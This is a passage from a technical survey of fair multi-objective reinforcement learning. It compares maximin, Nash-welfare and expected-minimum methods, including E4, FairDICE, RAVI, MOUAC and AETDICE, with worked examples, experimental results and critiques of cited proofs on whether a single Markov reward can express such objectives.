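MDQN did badly in this task because its value estimates start at zero, and the minimum stays at zero until the agent has found both types of item. This seldom happens early in training, so the agent has almost nothing to learn from. The same problem will affect other agents with rare rewards.

Species Conservation is a better test because its objectives conflict. The vector reward consists of the current numbers of endangered sea otters and of their prey. Training on the average reward produced the highest total return, 91, but the return on one objective was only 4. The maximin method raised the lower return to 27 and lowered the total to 65.

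In the traffic task, four times as many cars arrived from the north and south as from the east and west. The learned weights were 0.43 for the north and 0.30 for the south, but only 0.15 for the east and 0.12 for the west. In an exact solution, all roads with positive weights would have equal returns. The four roads' returns were close but not equal, which suggests that the agent nearly reached such a solution. Using more perturbed weights narrowed the gap between busy and quiet roads, and about 20 were enough.

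### Following the gradient of the worst-off

Ju and colleagues propose a simpler method that does without learned weights. They describe the objectives as agents, although a single controller makes all the decisions. The controller's policy is a neural network that gives a probability for each action. At every iteration, the algorithm

1. runs the current policy several times,
2. averages each agent's return over these runs and finds the agent with the lowest average,
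3. adjusts the network to raise that agent's expected return.

The third step uses the ordinary policy gradient. For m runs, the estimated direction of improvement is

(1/m) × the sum over runs of [the worst-off agent's return × the sum over steps of ∇ log π(action | state)],

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's parameters. Roughly, it makes an action more likely if the worst-off agent did well in the runs that contained it.

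In the game, the opponent now puts all the weight on the lowest return at every iteration instead of shifting it gradually. A greedy agent would switch between policies that each maximise only one objective. The policy gradient avoids this because it changes the action probabilities in small steps. In the three-action problem, it raises the probability of a1 when the first objective has the lower return and of a2 when the second does, so the policy moves towards an even mixture of the two actions. With a fixed step size, the policy keeps oscillating around that mixture.

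Sampling error matters most near the solution, where several returns are almost equal and a few lucky runs can make the wrong agent look worst off. Ju and colleagues call their gradient estimate unbiased, by which they mean that it approaches the true value as the number of runs grows. This property is usually called consistency, and a consistent estimate can still have a systematic error when the number of runs is small.

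In a test on a random problem with two states, two actions, two agents and three steps, the method came close to the best policy within 1,000 iterations, using 20 runs per iteration. The paper leaves the method's rate of convergence to other work. This test is much weaker evidence than the traffic experiment, but the method is easier to implement, and a designer could reasonably try it first.

Ju and colleagues do prove a guarantee for a different algorithm, which keeps the optimisation over occupancy measures and estimates its ingredients. After each run, it updates its estimates of the rewards and transition probabilities. It then solves the programme as if every uncertain quantity had the most favourable plausible value, which leads the controller to try actions it knows little about. For maximin, the total shortfall over K runs grows roughly in proportion to

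H²S√(AK),

where H is the number of steps in a run, S the number of states and A the number of actions. (This leaves out logarithms and terms that matter less as K grows.) The average shortfall per run therefore shrinks like 1/√K, so halving it takes about four times as many runs. The programme has variables for every combination of state, action, next state and step, which makes it impractical for large problems. The gradient method is meant for those.

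### Start states, exploration and guarantees

*On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Cousins, Asadi and colleagues, 2024) uses small examples to show that familiar shortcuts fail under maximin. In the first, there is only one state, and the agent chooses between the rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1) at every step. The only optimal memoryless policy tosses a fair coin each time, but policy iteration, a standard planning method, may never find it. Policy iteration computes the returns of the current policy, then chooses the action probabilities for the next step that would be best if those returns followed it.

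With γ = 0.9, always taking the first action has returns of (10, 0). If the next step takes the first action with probability q, the method predicts returns of (9 + q, 1 − q). The lower return is highest at q = 0, so the method switches to always taking the second action. It switches back on the next round and keeps alternating forever. Each round reverses the imbalance between the two actions' probabilities and multiplies it by γ/(1 − γ), until the policy always takes one action. The method therefore settles on equal probabilities only if γ is below ½.

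In another example, a run starts in one of two states before reaching this choice. One start gives the first person a bonus b, and the other gives it to the second person. After the first start, the best probability of taking the first action is

½ − b(1 − γ)/(2γ),

as long as b is at most γ/(1 − γ). (The paper prints this limit with the sign of the denominator reversed.) With γ = 0.9 and b = 2, the probability is 0.389 after the first start and 0.611 after the second, and both people have an expected return of 5.5.

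The linear programme's solution is computed for one set of starting probabilities. If both starts are equally likely, the solution is to choose by a fair coin flip, which gives each person an expected return of 5.5. But after either start, the person who got the bonus has an expected return of 6.5 and the other 4.5. A designer who wants balance from each start has to solve the programme separately for each one, or let the policy depend on where the run began.

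Exploration also needs more care. If there is a third action with rewards (⅔, ⅔), it becomes the best choice under maximin. Cousins and colleagues point out that if two ordinary learning algorithms, one for each person, took turns controlling the agent, neither would try this action often enough to learn its value, because it is not the best action for either person.

Cousins and colleagues present an algorithm called E⁴ (Equitable Explicit Explore Exploit) and prove a guarantee for a class of welfare functions that includes the minimum. The guarantee applies to whole policies, since a single action from a randomised policy can't be fair or unfair by itself. At each step, the agent either explores or announces a policy. With high probability, every policy it announces is within a chosen margin of the best, and the number of exploratory steps stays below a bound that grows only polynomially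 with the size of the problem. This holds even if an adversary moves the agent to any state and changes the welfare function after each announcement. The guarantee does not cover the exploratory steps, during which one group may do badly.

### Learning from recorded data

Where exploration is dangerous or expensive, the agent may have only a fixed set of recorded runs. Its estimates are unreliable for actions that seldom appear in the data, and an agent that maximises its estimated returns tends to pick actions whose value it has overestimated. To counter this, Ju and colleagues subtract a penalty for uncertainty from every estimated reward before solving their programme.

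*FairDICE* instead penalises a policy for moving away from the data. It maximises

u(G₁) + … + u(Gₙ) − β × (the distance between the policy's occupancy measure and that of the data),

where Gᵢ is here the expected return on objective i, u is a strictly concave utility function, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The method learns a weight for each objective along with a value for each state. It then gives each recorded action an importance that depends on

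weighted reward + γ × value of the next state − value of the current state.

The method gives more weight to actions with high scores and none to sufficiently bad ones. Finally, it trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions in proportion to their weights.

The learned weights serve a similar purpose to the opponent's weights. Under α-fairness, the weight on an objective is its expected return raised to the power −α. If two objectives have returns of 1 and 2, the objective with the lower return gets twice the weight of the other at α = 1 and 1,024 times the weight at α = 10. As α grows, nearly all the weight goes to the objective with the lowest return.

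An example from *FairDICE* has the same difficulty as the three-action problem. The agent chooses once between two actions, with returns (1, 4) and (3, 1). Nash welfare is highest when it takes the first action with probability 0.583, for expected returns of (1.83, 2.75). But the two actions tie under the learned weights, so maximizing the weighted sum doesn't identify this mixture. Adding the penalty for leaving the data gives the weighted problem a single solution, which is also the solution to the original problem. The entropy bonus in Park and colleagues' method similarly selects one policy.

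In a maze with three goals, one for each objective, the method learned from 300 runs of an agent that moved at random. The table compares the data with two policies trained on it. Jain's index measures how equal the returns are and is 1 when they are all the same.

| Policy | Total return | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 0.024 | 0.710 |
| Trained for the highest total | 0.086 | 0.500 |
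| Trained for Nash welfare | 0.082 | 0.996 |

Training for Nash welfare made the returns almost equal, with a total about 5% below the highest. On five simulated robot tasks with two objectives, *FairDICE* matched or exceeded the Nash welfare of earlier methods, even after a search over 30 sets of weights for each. *FairDICE* doesn't need that search, but the user must still choose β. Reducing β usually improved the results, but on one task it made them steadily worse, probably because the data already contained well-balanced runs.

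These results are for Nash welfare, not maximin. In the choice between (1, 4) and (3, 1), the maximin policy takes the first action with probability 0.4 and gives both objectives an expected return of 2.2, while the Nash welfare policy gives one objective only 1.83. The highest α in the reported experiments is 1.25, which is far from maximin.

In theory, a version for the plain minimum would need only a small change. The designer could replace the sum of utilities with the lowest expected return, and require the learned weights to be non-negative and add up to 1, as in the dual programme. The minimum is not strictly concave, but the penalty for leaving the data would still make the solution unique. It is unclear how well this would work on real data, because the agent would have to estimate from the same limited data which objective has the lowest expected return.

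## Computing a policy that raises the expected minimum of each run

The linear programme for SER doesn't help under ESR, because two policies with the same occupancy measure can divide the rewards differently within runs. The designer can instead plan over the augmented state, but the number of augmented states makes this difficult.

### The recursion

Suppose a run has T steps. The earlier recursion for the augmented state is easiest to work through by counting the steps left, k, instead of the steps taken. The best expected final minimum is then

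V(s, z, 0) = the lowest entry of z

V(s, z, k) = the maximum over actions of the expected value of V(next state, z + γ^(T−k) × reward, k − 1).

Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, prove by induction on k that this recursion gives the best achievable score, whether the score is the minimum or any other function of the return. Here γ multiplies the reward, whereas in the ordinary Bellman equation it multiplies the value of the next state. The difference arises because the minimum applies to totals discounted from the start of the run, and T − k steps have already passed when the reward arrives.

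The agent may need to know k even without discounting. Suppose each run of the three-action problem has two steps, but in half of the runs a delay uses up the first. When both totals are zero, the best action is (1, 1) with one step left and (3, 0) with two. An agent that knows the time scores 2 on average, compared with 1.5 for one that doesn't. Peng, Tian and Fain claim in the full version of their paper that an agent that ignores the time can lose almost the whole score. Their example, which uses the utility function x₁ + x₂², doesn't prove this, because always taking the first of its two actions earns at least half of the best score.

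### Three rounds and two claimants

Suppose an agent has three rounds to help two claimants. In each round it serves one of them, and with probability one half it succeeds and adds 1 to that claimant's total. Rewards are not discounted and the environment has only one state, so the agent needs to track only the two totals and the number of rounds left.

The calculation works backwards from the end of the run, where the value is the lower of the two totals. With one round left and totals of (1, 0), serving the second claimant leads to (1, 1) if it succeeds and (1, 0) if it fails, so its value is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. The table shows the steps back to the start, with the success term first in each sum and the failure term second. Situations that differ only in which claimant is ahead have the same value, so the table lists one of each pair.

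| Rounds left | Totals so far | Serve the first claimant | Serve the second claimant | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = 0 | ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = 0 | ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | (2, 0) | ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = 0 | ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 | ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (0, 0) | ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0 = 0.25 | ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
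| 2 | (1, 0) | ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.5 | ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | ½ × 0.75 + ½ × 0.25 = 0.5 | ½ × 0.75 + ½ × 0.25 = 0.5 | 0.5 |

The best policy serves either claimant until the first success and then serves the other. Its expected minimum is 0.5, because both claimants get something exactly when at least two of the three rounds succeed, which happens in four of the eight equally likely patterns.

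A fixed schedule doesn't change after a success, and the best one serves one claimant twice and the other once. The first claimant gets something with probability ¾ and the second with probability ½, so the expected minimum is ¾ × ½ = 0.375.

Tossing a fair coin in each round chooses one of eight schedules at random. Two of them serve the same claimant three times and score 0, and the other six score 0.375, so the average is 6/8 × 0.375, or about 0.281. No other memoryless policy does better, because a fair coin is the most likely to give both claimants a turn. Under SER, though, the coin is optimal, because its expected totals are (0.75, 0.75) and no policy can average more than 1.5 successes in three rounds.

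With γ = 0.9, successes in the three rounds are worth 1, 0.9 and 0.81, and the best score falls to 0.44. A success in the last round can now raise the minimum even if both claimants have already had one. Their totals are then 1 and 0.9, so the agent should serve the one whose success came later.

The recursion needs the full reward distribution, not just its mean. A planner that replaced each uncertain success with a guaranteed reward of 0.5 would predict a minimum of 0.5 for the fixed schedule, whose true score is 0.375. It would also predict no benefit from choosing actions based on observed rewards.

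### How the table grows, and an earlier shortcut

With rewards of 0 or 1 and no discount, each objective's total can take T + 1 values after T steps, so d objectives give up to (T + 1)ᵈ combinations of totals for every state. For 100 steps, that is about 10,000 combinations with two objectives and 10 billion with five. Discounting increases the number further, because each total then also depends on when the rewards arrive. After three steps, one objective's undiscounted total has four possible values, but its discounted total can have eight, and that number can double with every further step.

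Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this growth by leaving the accrued reward out of the table. Their method, Welfare Q-learning, stores one vector Q(s, a) for each state and action, an estimate of the future rewards on every objective. The agent tracks its accrued reward z while acting and, after t steps, usually takes the action with the highest

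W(z + γᵗQ(s, a)),

where W is the welfare function, such as the minimum. It sometimes takes a random action to explore. After each step, it moves Q(s, a) towards the reward plus γ times the vector at the next state with the highest welfare.

The accrued reward therefore affects which action the agent takes but not what it learns about the future. The method also averages future rewards before applying W, as SER does. Suppose the agent has accrued no reward and can choose between a certain reward of (1, 1) and a gamble with equal chances of (4, 0) and (0, 4). The gamble averages (2, 2), so the agent takes it and gets a minimum of 0 in every run.

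Fan and colleagues' proof that the table converges relies on the false lemma that each update brings any two tables closer together. A counterexample has one state, two actions with rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1), and γ = 0.9. If the future always consisted of the first action, the table would contain (10, 0) for that action and (9, 1) for the second. The second has the higher minimum and the higher Nash welfare, so the next update would use it instead. Likewise, if the future always consisted of the second action, the next update would switch to the first, so there is no fixed table to converge to. The entries may still settle if the learning rate shrinks over time, but the proof doesn't establish this.

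Their case for remembering rewards is stronger. One example extends the luck problem to n people. A random person first receives 1, and the agent then gives 1 to everyone except one person it chooses. The expected minimum is 1 if the agent remembers who received the first reward and at most 1/n if it doesn't, so the gap grows with n. In a simulated taxi task, an agent using the same table also got higher Nash welfare when it took its accrued reward into account than when it ignored it.

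### Rounding the accrued reward

Reward-Aware Value Iteration (RAVI), an algorithm by Peng, Tian and Fain, puts the accrued reward back into the table, rounding each total down to a multiple of a chosen spacing α after every step. Each objective then has about T/α possible totals, so the recursion fills in a finite table.

Each rounding lowers a total by less than α, so after T steps the recorded minimum is less than Tα below the true one. The planner finds the best policy for the recorded minimum, and that policy's true score is at least as high as its recorded score. Its true score is therefore less than Tα below the best possible score. A spacing of α = ε/T keeps this error below ε.

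The general theorem covers any uniformly continuous welfare function, which means that for every ε there is a distance δ such that two lists of returns less than δ apart differ in welfare by less than ε. It sets α = δ/(Td) and gives a running time of order

|S|²|A|(dT²/δ)ᵈ,

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Counting the algorithm's loops adds a factor of roughly T/(d + 1), because the table has a layer for every time step. The time is polynomial in the number of states but exponential in the number of objectives. For a run of 100 steps with an error below 1, the simpler bound for the minimum allows α = 0.01. That means about 100 million combinations of totals with two objectives and 10²⁰ with five.

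The minimum meets the continuity condition with δ = ε, since changing the returns by a total of ε can't change their minimum by more than ε. Peng, Tian and Fain call this condition smoothness, but the minimum meets it despite having a sharp corner. The theorem also assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the designer may have to rescale every objective in the same way.

The reward must also be a fixed function of the state and action, although transitions may be random. The three-round example breaks this condition, but it can be fixed by having the next state record whether the attempt succeeded and giving the reward on leaving that state. For endless discounted tasks, the agent can plan for a limited number of steps and ignore the rest. With γ = 0.9, two objectives and an allowed error of 0.1 from stopping early, the formula in the full version gives 50 steps. Rounding down is risky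 here because it removes every late reward worth less than α. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the agent records no rewards after the first 22 steps.

When the model is unknown, a second algorithm tries the least-used actions until it has good estimates for some of the states, then uses RAVI to plan among those states. Peng, Tian and Fain prove a similar guarantee for this algorithm but report no experiments.

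### Why an exact fast method is unlikely

Fan and colleagues prove that approximating the best expected Nash welfare to within some constant factor is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast algorithm for it. Their proof turns a division problem into a reinforcement learning task with a deterministic environment. The items to divide arrive one at a time, and each action gives the current item to one person, whose reward is the item's value to them. A good policy would therefore produce a good division, and approximating the best division is already known to be hard.

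A similar construction extends the proof to the minimum. Suppose items are divided between two people who agree on the value of each one. The best minimum equals half the total value exactly when the items can be split into two sets of equal value. Deciding whether such a split exists is the partition problem, which is NP-complete, so finding the exact optimum is NP-hard even with two objectives. RAVI is consistent with both results because it allows a small error and its running time grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

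### The taxi experiments

Peng, Tian and Fain tested RAVI on a taxi that serves several groups of passengers on a 15 × 15 grid, with 100 steps and no discounting. They compared it with Welfare Q-learning and with two policies that spend equal time on each group in turn, one planned from a model and the other learned from experience. The table gives the average number of deliveries to the worst-served group over ten runs.

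| Groups | RAVI | Rotation, planned | Rotation, learned | Welfare Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.00 | 4.07 | 3.48 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.66 | 2.03 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 1.70 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 1.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

An equally weighted sum scored zero in every row. RAVI was clearly best with four or five groups, but both rotating policies beat it with two, and the learned rotating policy was slightly ahead with three.

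RAVI should find the exact optimum here, because the task is deterministic and a spacing of 1 loses nothing when the totals are whole numbers. Another result in the same paper suggests that it didn't. When RAVI maximised a smooth approximation to the minimum with two groups, it scored 5.279, which corresponds to 5 deliveries for one group and 6 for the other. If the layout was the same, a minimum of 5 was possible, but RAVI reached only 3 when it maximised the minimum directly.

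The problem may be the size of the table, perhaps because some tables were too small to hold large totals. Filling a table of a given size should take about as long for one welfare function as for another, but the full version reports times for five groups that range from 0.04 to 118.63 hours. Whatever the cause, the experiment is poor evidence of how well RAVI maximises the minimum, though this does not affect the theorem.

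With two groups, coarser spacing also reduced the lowest number of deliveries from 3 to 1 at α = 1.5 and to 0 at α = 2. If each delivery earns 1, rounding can erase that reward before the next delivery, so the recorded total never grows. A designer should keep α below the size of a typical reward, even when a larger value would make the table small enough to be practical.

### Learning with an actor and a critic

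In larger problems, neural networks can replace the table. The policy gradient described earlier makes actions more likely when the runs that contain them go well. Under ESR, the policy network also needs the accrued reward as an input, and the time if the state doesn't already include it.

Credit assignment has to change too. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action only with later rewards, since the action can't affect earlier ones. Applying the minimum to later rewards alone gives the wrong credit. In the three-round example, suppose the first claimant already has 1 and the second then succeeds in the last round. The later reward is (0, 1), which has a minimum of 0, but the success raised the final minimum from 0 to 1.

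Expected utility policy gradient (EUPG), which Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé proposed in 2018, credits every action with the score of the whole run. As Peng, Pauwels and Baier (2025), in *Multi-Objective Utility Actor Critic with Utility Critic for Nonlinear Utility Function*, present it, the direction of improvement is

E[u(R) × the sum over steps of ∇ log π(action | state, accrued reward)],

where R is the return of the run and u is the utility function, here the minimum. This is correct on average but noisy, because a bad action gets full credit whenever the rest of the run goes well.

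Actor-critic methods reduce such noise by training a second network, the critic, to predict how well the policy (the actor) will do. The update depends on whether a run went better or worse than predicted. But an ordinary critic predicts average returns, and taking the minimum of those averages gives SER. In the three-round example, if the best policy tosses a coin to choose whom to serve first, its expected totals are (0.75, 0.75). This critic would predict a minimum of 0.75, but the true expected minimum is 0.5.

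Reymond, Hayes and colleagues (2023) solve this with MOCAC, a method whose critic learns the probabilities of different future returns. MOCAC adds the accrued reward to each possible future return and applies the utility function before averaging. It divides each objective's range into N categories and learns a probability for every combination, so the critic has Nᵈ outputs for d objectives. With 11 categories, that is 121 outputs for two objectives and 161,051 for five. The designer also has to choose each objective's range in advance.

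Peng, Pauwels and Baier use a critic that predicts the expected final utility directly from the state and accrued reward, so it needs only one output however many objectives there are. In the three-round example, a perfect critic for the best policy would reproduce the last column of the table. With totals of (1, 0) and two rounds left, the value is 0.75. Serving the second claimant leads to a value of 1 or 0.5, which averages 0.75. Serving the first leads to 0.5 either way, so the actor learns not to serve the first claimant there.

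Their algorithm, MOUAC, trains the critic on the final utility of each run. To update the actor, it averages the critic's predictions over all later steps of the run and subtracts the current prediction. Their proof that this estimate is unbiased uses the true expected utilities instead of the critic's predictions, so a critic that is still learning can bias the actor's updates.

In the Fishwood task, the agent has 13 steps to catch fish and gather wood. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.25 for fish and 0.65 for wood, and the utility is the smaller of the number of fish and half the amount of wood, rounded down. MOUAC reached a utility of about 1.4 and MOCAC about 1.3, but Peng, Pauwels and Baier note that MOCAC's original paper reported 1.4. The two methods may therefore be equally good at this task, although MOUAC has fewer settings to tune.

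Another task has two parallel rails. Moving along one adds to the first objective, moving along the other adds to the second, and crossing between them subtracts 0.5 from both. Actions succeed with probability 0.75, and the utility is the smaller of twice the first total and the second total. For rails of length 60, Peng, Pauwels and Baier tested a simple policy that crosses over when the imbalance exceeds a threshold. Its best expected utility was about 20, compared with about 40 if actions never failed, and thresholds from 8 to 15 did almost equally well. Correcting the imbalance at every step would lose too much reward to crossings. EUPG and MOUAC both learned policies that scored about 20, but MOUAC needed fewer runs, which suggests that the utility critic mainly makes learning faster.

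### Learning for both criteria from recorded data

All of these learning methods need new runs. AETDICE, the method of Kim and colleagues for objectives of the form G(E[F(R)]), learns from recorded ones. It first adds the accrued reward and time to every recorded step, and then replaces each reward with the change it causes in F:

new reward = F(accrued reward + reward) − F(accrued reward).

If F is zero at the start, these changes in F add up to F(R) over a run because the intermediate values cancel. Under ESR, F can be the minimum itself, so the new rewards add up to the minimum of the run. Standard algorithms for learning from recorded data can maximise this total without further modification. The minimum is not differentiable everywhere, but that causes no problem here either.

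Kim and colleagues argue that rewarding each change gives the agent more frequent feedback than a single score at the end. The benefit is smaller for the minimum than for the utilities they tested. In the three-round example, the first success earns no reward because the other claimant still has 0. The agent receives a reward of 1 only after a later success for that claimant. With five objectives all at zero, the agent would need a success on each before receiving any reward. A smooth approximation to the minimum would reward some of the earlier steps.

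When G is also non-linear, the value of an action depends on the policy's average results over all runs. AETDICE then works much like *FairDICE*, except that it learns a weight for each entry of F and a value for each augmented state and time step. AETDICE can therefore handle both SER and ESR.

In the taxi task, Kim and colleagues examined step 25, when the agent had already served group 1 three times. As expected from the accrued reward, the policy trained for ESR switched to group 2, while the one trained for SER continued with group 1.

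The general method, AETDICE, wasn't always the best choice for ESR alone. In a simulated walking robot with two objectives, it scored 1067 when set to the ESR objective, while a standard algorithm with the new rewards scored 1251. A weighted sum with all its weight on one objective scored 1221. The utility in this test favoured high returns on a single objective, so these scores show little about how well either method would balance the two.

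Recorded data may also contain too few examples of the situations an ESR agent needs to learn from. A thousand visits to a junction may be enough to learn an ordinary policy, but an ESR agent must also learn what to do there when one group is far behind. If the agent that produced the data always kept the groups level, or always favoured the same one, the data will contain few or no such cases.

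## Trying to replace the minimum with a single reward signal

Planning over accrued rewards and learning weights for the objectives both take more work than ordinary reinforcement learning. To avoid that work, a designer might try giving a standard algorithm a single Markov reward, which is one number per step that depends only on the current state and action. This works under RSR, because the minimum of each step's rewards is already such a number. Under SER and ESR, whether it works depends on what the designer expects the reward to do.

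### Making one policy optimal, or ranking them all

If the best policy is deterministic and memoryless, a designer who knows it can easily write a reward for it. Skalse and Abate do this with a reward of 0 for the action the policy takes in each state and −1 for any other action. This is of little practical use, because the designer must already know the policy that training is meant to find.

A single reward also fails when the policy has to randomise. With a single reward, every state has a set of best actions, and any policy that chooses only among them is optimal, whatever the probabilities. In the three-action problem, with rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), a reward that makes a coin toss between a1 and a2 optimal therefore makes always taking a1 optimal too. With γ = 0.9, an algorithm that returns a deterministic memoryless policy for this problem has an SER score of at most 10,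 whatever reward the designer writes, compared with 15 for the coin toss. Skalse and Abate give the example of rock, paper, scissors, where no Markov reward makes playing all three with equal probability the only optimal policy.

Skalse and Abate prefer a stricter test, in which the reward must rank every pair of policies as the original objective does, because algorithms rarely find the best policy in a complex task and the reward must also favour the better of two imperfect ones. Equal weights fail this test in the three-action problem. They make the coin toss optimal, but they also give a return of 15 for always taking a1 and 10 for always taking a3, although the minimum returns of these policies are 0 and 10. An agent that had learned to take a3 could raise its reward by switching to a1, which would reduce its minimum return from 10 to 0.

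### Why only weighted sums can match a ranking

Suppose an objective ranks policies by their expected returns J₁, …, Jₖ. Skalse and Abate prove that if a single Markov reward produces the same ranking, then so does some weighted sum of the original rewards. The single reward must use the same states, actions, transition probabilities, starting probabilities and discount factor. The weights may be zero or negative.

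The proof uses the occupancy measure:

1. Every expected return is a linear function of the occupancy measure, and so is the expected total of the single reward.
2. Two policies with the same J₁, …, Jₖ tie under the objective, so they must have the same total under the single reward.
3. Any change in the occupancy measure that leaves J₁, …, Jₖ unchanged therefore leaves the single reward's total unchanged.
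4. A linear function with this property is a weighted sum of J₁, …, Jₖ, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

The third step requires being able to move a short distance in every direction without leaving the set of occupancy measures. Skalse and Abate justify this by calling the set open, which is incorrect because the set includes its edges, where the occupancy measures of deterministic policies lie. The proof still works because it needs only one point away from the edges, such as the occupancy measure of a policy that gives every action a positive probability. The theorem resembles Harsanyi's theorem on combining people's preferences, but covers only the lotteries that some policy can produce.

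A shorter argument works for maximin. Suppose the agent tosses a coin at the start of the run to choose between taking a1 forever and taking a2 forever. Under any single reward, the expected total of this mixture is the average of the two policies' totals, so if those policies tie, the mixture ties with them. Under maximin, the two policies tie at 0 but the mixture scores 15.

Skalse and Abate show in a corollary that no single reward can match maximin's ranking of policies unless one objective has the lowest expected return under every policy. In that case the designer can use that objective's reward and ignore the others.

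This claim is slightly too strong. Suppose two business partners share all profits and losses, and the second owns twice as many shares as the first, so the second's expected return is always twice the first's. The first partner has the minimum under a policy with returns of (10, 20), and the second has it under a policy with returns of (−10, −20). Neither partner is always worst off, yet the first partner's reward ranks all policies correctly, because a higher profit or a smaller loss always raises the minimum.

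The proof of the corollary assumes that the minimum is "non-linear" whenever no single objective is always lowest. But Skalse and Abate count any strictly increasing function of a weighted sum as linear, and the minimum in this example is such a function, because it equals 2J₁ when J₁ is negative and J₁ otherwise.

Under a corrected condition, a single reward can match the minimum only when one of the objectives already ranks all policies as the minimum does. Some objective must be lowest throughout a region of the possible occupancy measures, and a matching reward has to rank policies in that region as this objective does. Both are linear, so if their rankings agree in the region, they agree everywhere. The correction adds only cases like the partners', in which the objectives that are each lowest for some policies measure the same aim on different scales.

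### Floors and other constraints

Designers often want to maximise one objective subject to a floor on another. Skalse and Abate rank policies below the floor by the constrained objective, and the rest by the objective being maximised. They show as a corollary that a single reward can match this ranking only when no policy reaches the floor, every policy reaches it, or the two objectives rank all policies alike.

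Suppose that in the three-action problem, with γ = 0.9, the first objective must have an expected return of at least 12. The best policy takes a1 with probability 0.4 and a2 with probability 0.6, which gives expected returns of (12, 18). No weighting of the objectives makes this the only optimal policy. With equal weights it is optimal, but so is always taking a2, which gives a return of 0 on the first objective. With any more weight on the first objective, the best policy always takes a1, and the return on the second objective is 0.

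Skalse and Abate prove similar results for two other rules, one that puts the objectives in a strict order of priority and one that counts how many of them reach their targets. They also describe work by Miura on tasks defined by a set of acceptable policies and a set of unacceptable ones. With constraints, a policy is acceptable if it meets every constraint, and with a single reward, it is acceptable if it is optimal. Miura found that constraints can express every such task that a single reward can, and some that it can't.

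None of this prevents an agent from learning the task. If a function U of the expected returns is smooth, Skalse and Abate suggest following its gradient, which by the chain rule is

(∂U/∂J₁) × the gradient of J₁ + … + (∂U/∂Jₖ) × the gradient of Jₖ.

At each update, the agent follows a weighted sum of the objectives, with weights that depend on its current returns. A sequence of single rewards can therefore replace the minimum, although no fixed reward can. The method of Park and colleagues relies on this by adjusting the weights during training.

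The designer should be careful with the smooth version of maximin that Skalse and Abate propose for this purpose:

(J₁e^(−kJ₁) + … + Jₙe^(−kJₙ))/(e^(−kJ₁) + … + e^(−kJₙ)).

An average of the returns weighted by exp(−k × return) approaches the minimum as k grows, but a higher return on one objective can lower the score. With k = 1, returns of (0, 1) score 0.27, while returns of (0, 3) score only 0.14. An agent that followed the score's gradient would therefore sometimes lower one objective's return without raising the other's. By contrast, the soft maximin described earlier, a negative sum of exponentials, rises whenever any return does.

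### Paying for each rise in the minimum

A single reward on the original states also fails under ESR. In the two-step version of the three-action problem, taking a1 twice or a2 twice scores 0, while taking each once scores 3 in either order. No single reward, even one that depends on the time step, can rank both plans that mix the actions above both plans that repeat one. Across each pair of plans, a1 and a2 each appear once at each step, so the two pairs have the same total reward.

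Skalse and Abate prove a related result for one objective and a discount factor of at least 0.5. If two Markov rewards rank all conceivable runs in the same order, then the return under one is a positive multiple of the return under the other, plus a constant. A designer therefore can't make an agent cautious by finding a Markov reward whose return is the logarithm of the original return. Skalse and Abate mention an exception for tree-shaped environments, where only one path leads to each state. The current state then determines the whole history, so a Markov reward can make the new return any function of the original one.

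Adding the accrued reward to the state gives the agent the part of this information that it needs. If z is the accrued reward before step t and r is the new vector reward, the designer pays the agent

min(z + γᵗr) − min(z),

which is the change in the minimum. As in the method of Kim and colleagues, these payments add up to the minimum of the final return. In the luck problem, where the first reward is (4, 0) or (0, 4) at random, the first payment is always 0. The second is 4 if the agent balances the two objectives and 0 if it doesn't.

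The discount needs some care. The accrued reward already includes it, so discounting the payments again would favour early rises in the minimum over late ones. For an algorithm that always applies γ, the designer can store y = z/γᵗ instead of z. The payment is then min(y + r) − min(y), and the next value of y is (y + r)/γ. The discounted sum of these payments is the minimum of the return, and no payment is larger in size than the largest single reward. With two objectives, the lead L = y₁ − y₂ is again all that the agent needs to store. Its payment for a reward of (r₁, r₂) is

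min(L + r₁, r₂) − min(L, 0).

This is an ordinary discounted problem with one extra number in the state. Its reward passes the stricter test, because every policy's expected total equals its ESR score. Skalse and Abate's theorem does not rule it out, because that result applies only when the states are unchanged. The reward doesn't make planning any faster, since the agent still has to handle all the augmented states.

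The same method doesn't work for SER. The expected sum of the rewards is the average of the minimums, but SER is the minimum of the averages. If the agent tosses a coin once and then takes the same action for both steps, its SER score is 3, but every reward is 0. No other reward given within a run can fix this, however much history the designer adds to the state. The coin toss's expected total would still be the average of the totals for taking a1 twice and taking a2 twice, whereas SER scores those two plans 0 each and the coin toss 3.

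If the agent can keep its record of past rewards between runs, the designer can at least get closer to SER by treating many runs as one long run, averaging each objective's return over those runs, and rewarding the agent for each rise in the lowest average.

### The reward hypothesis

These results bear on the "reward hypothesis", associated with Richard Sutton, that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single reward. Skalse and Abate compare their theorem with two earlier papers on what rewards can express. One, by Abel and colleagues (2021), considers three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of runs. For each kind, they find at least one task that no Markov reward expresses, and they give algorithms that compute a suitable reward when one exists. They don't give a general condition for when such a reward exists, whereas Skalse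 and Abate give one for objectives that depend on expected returns.

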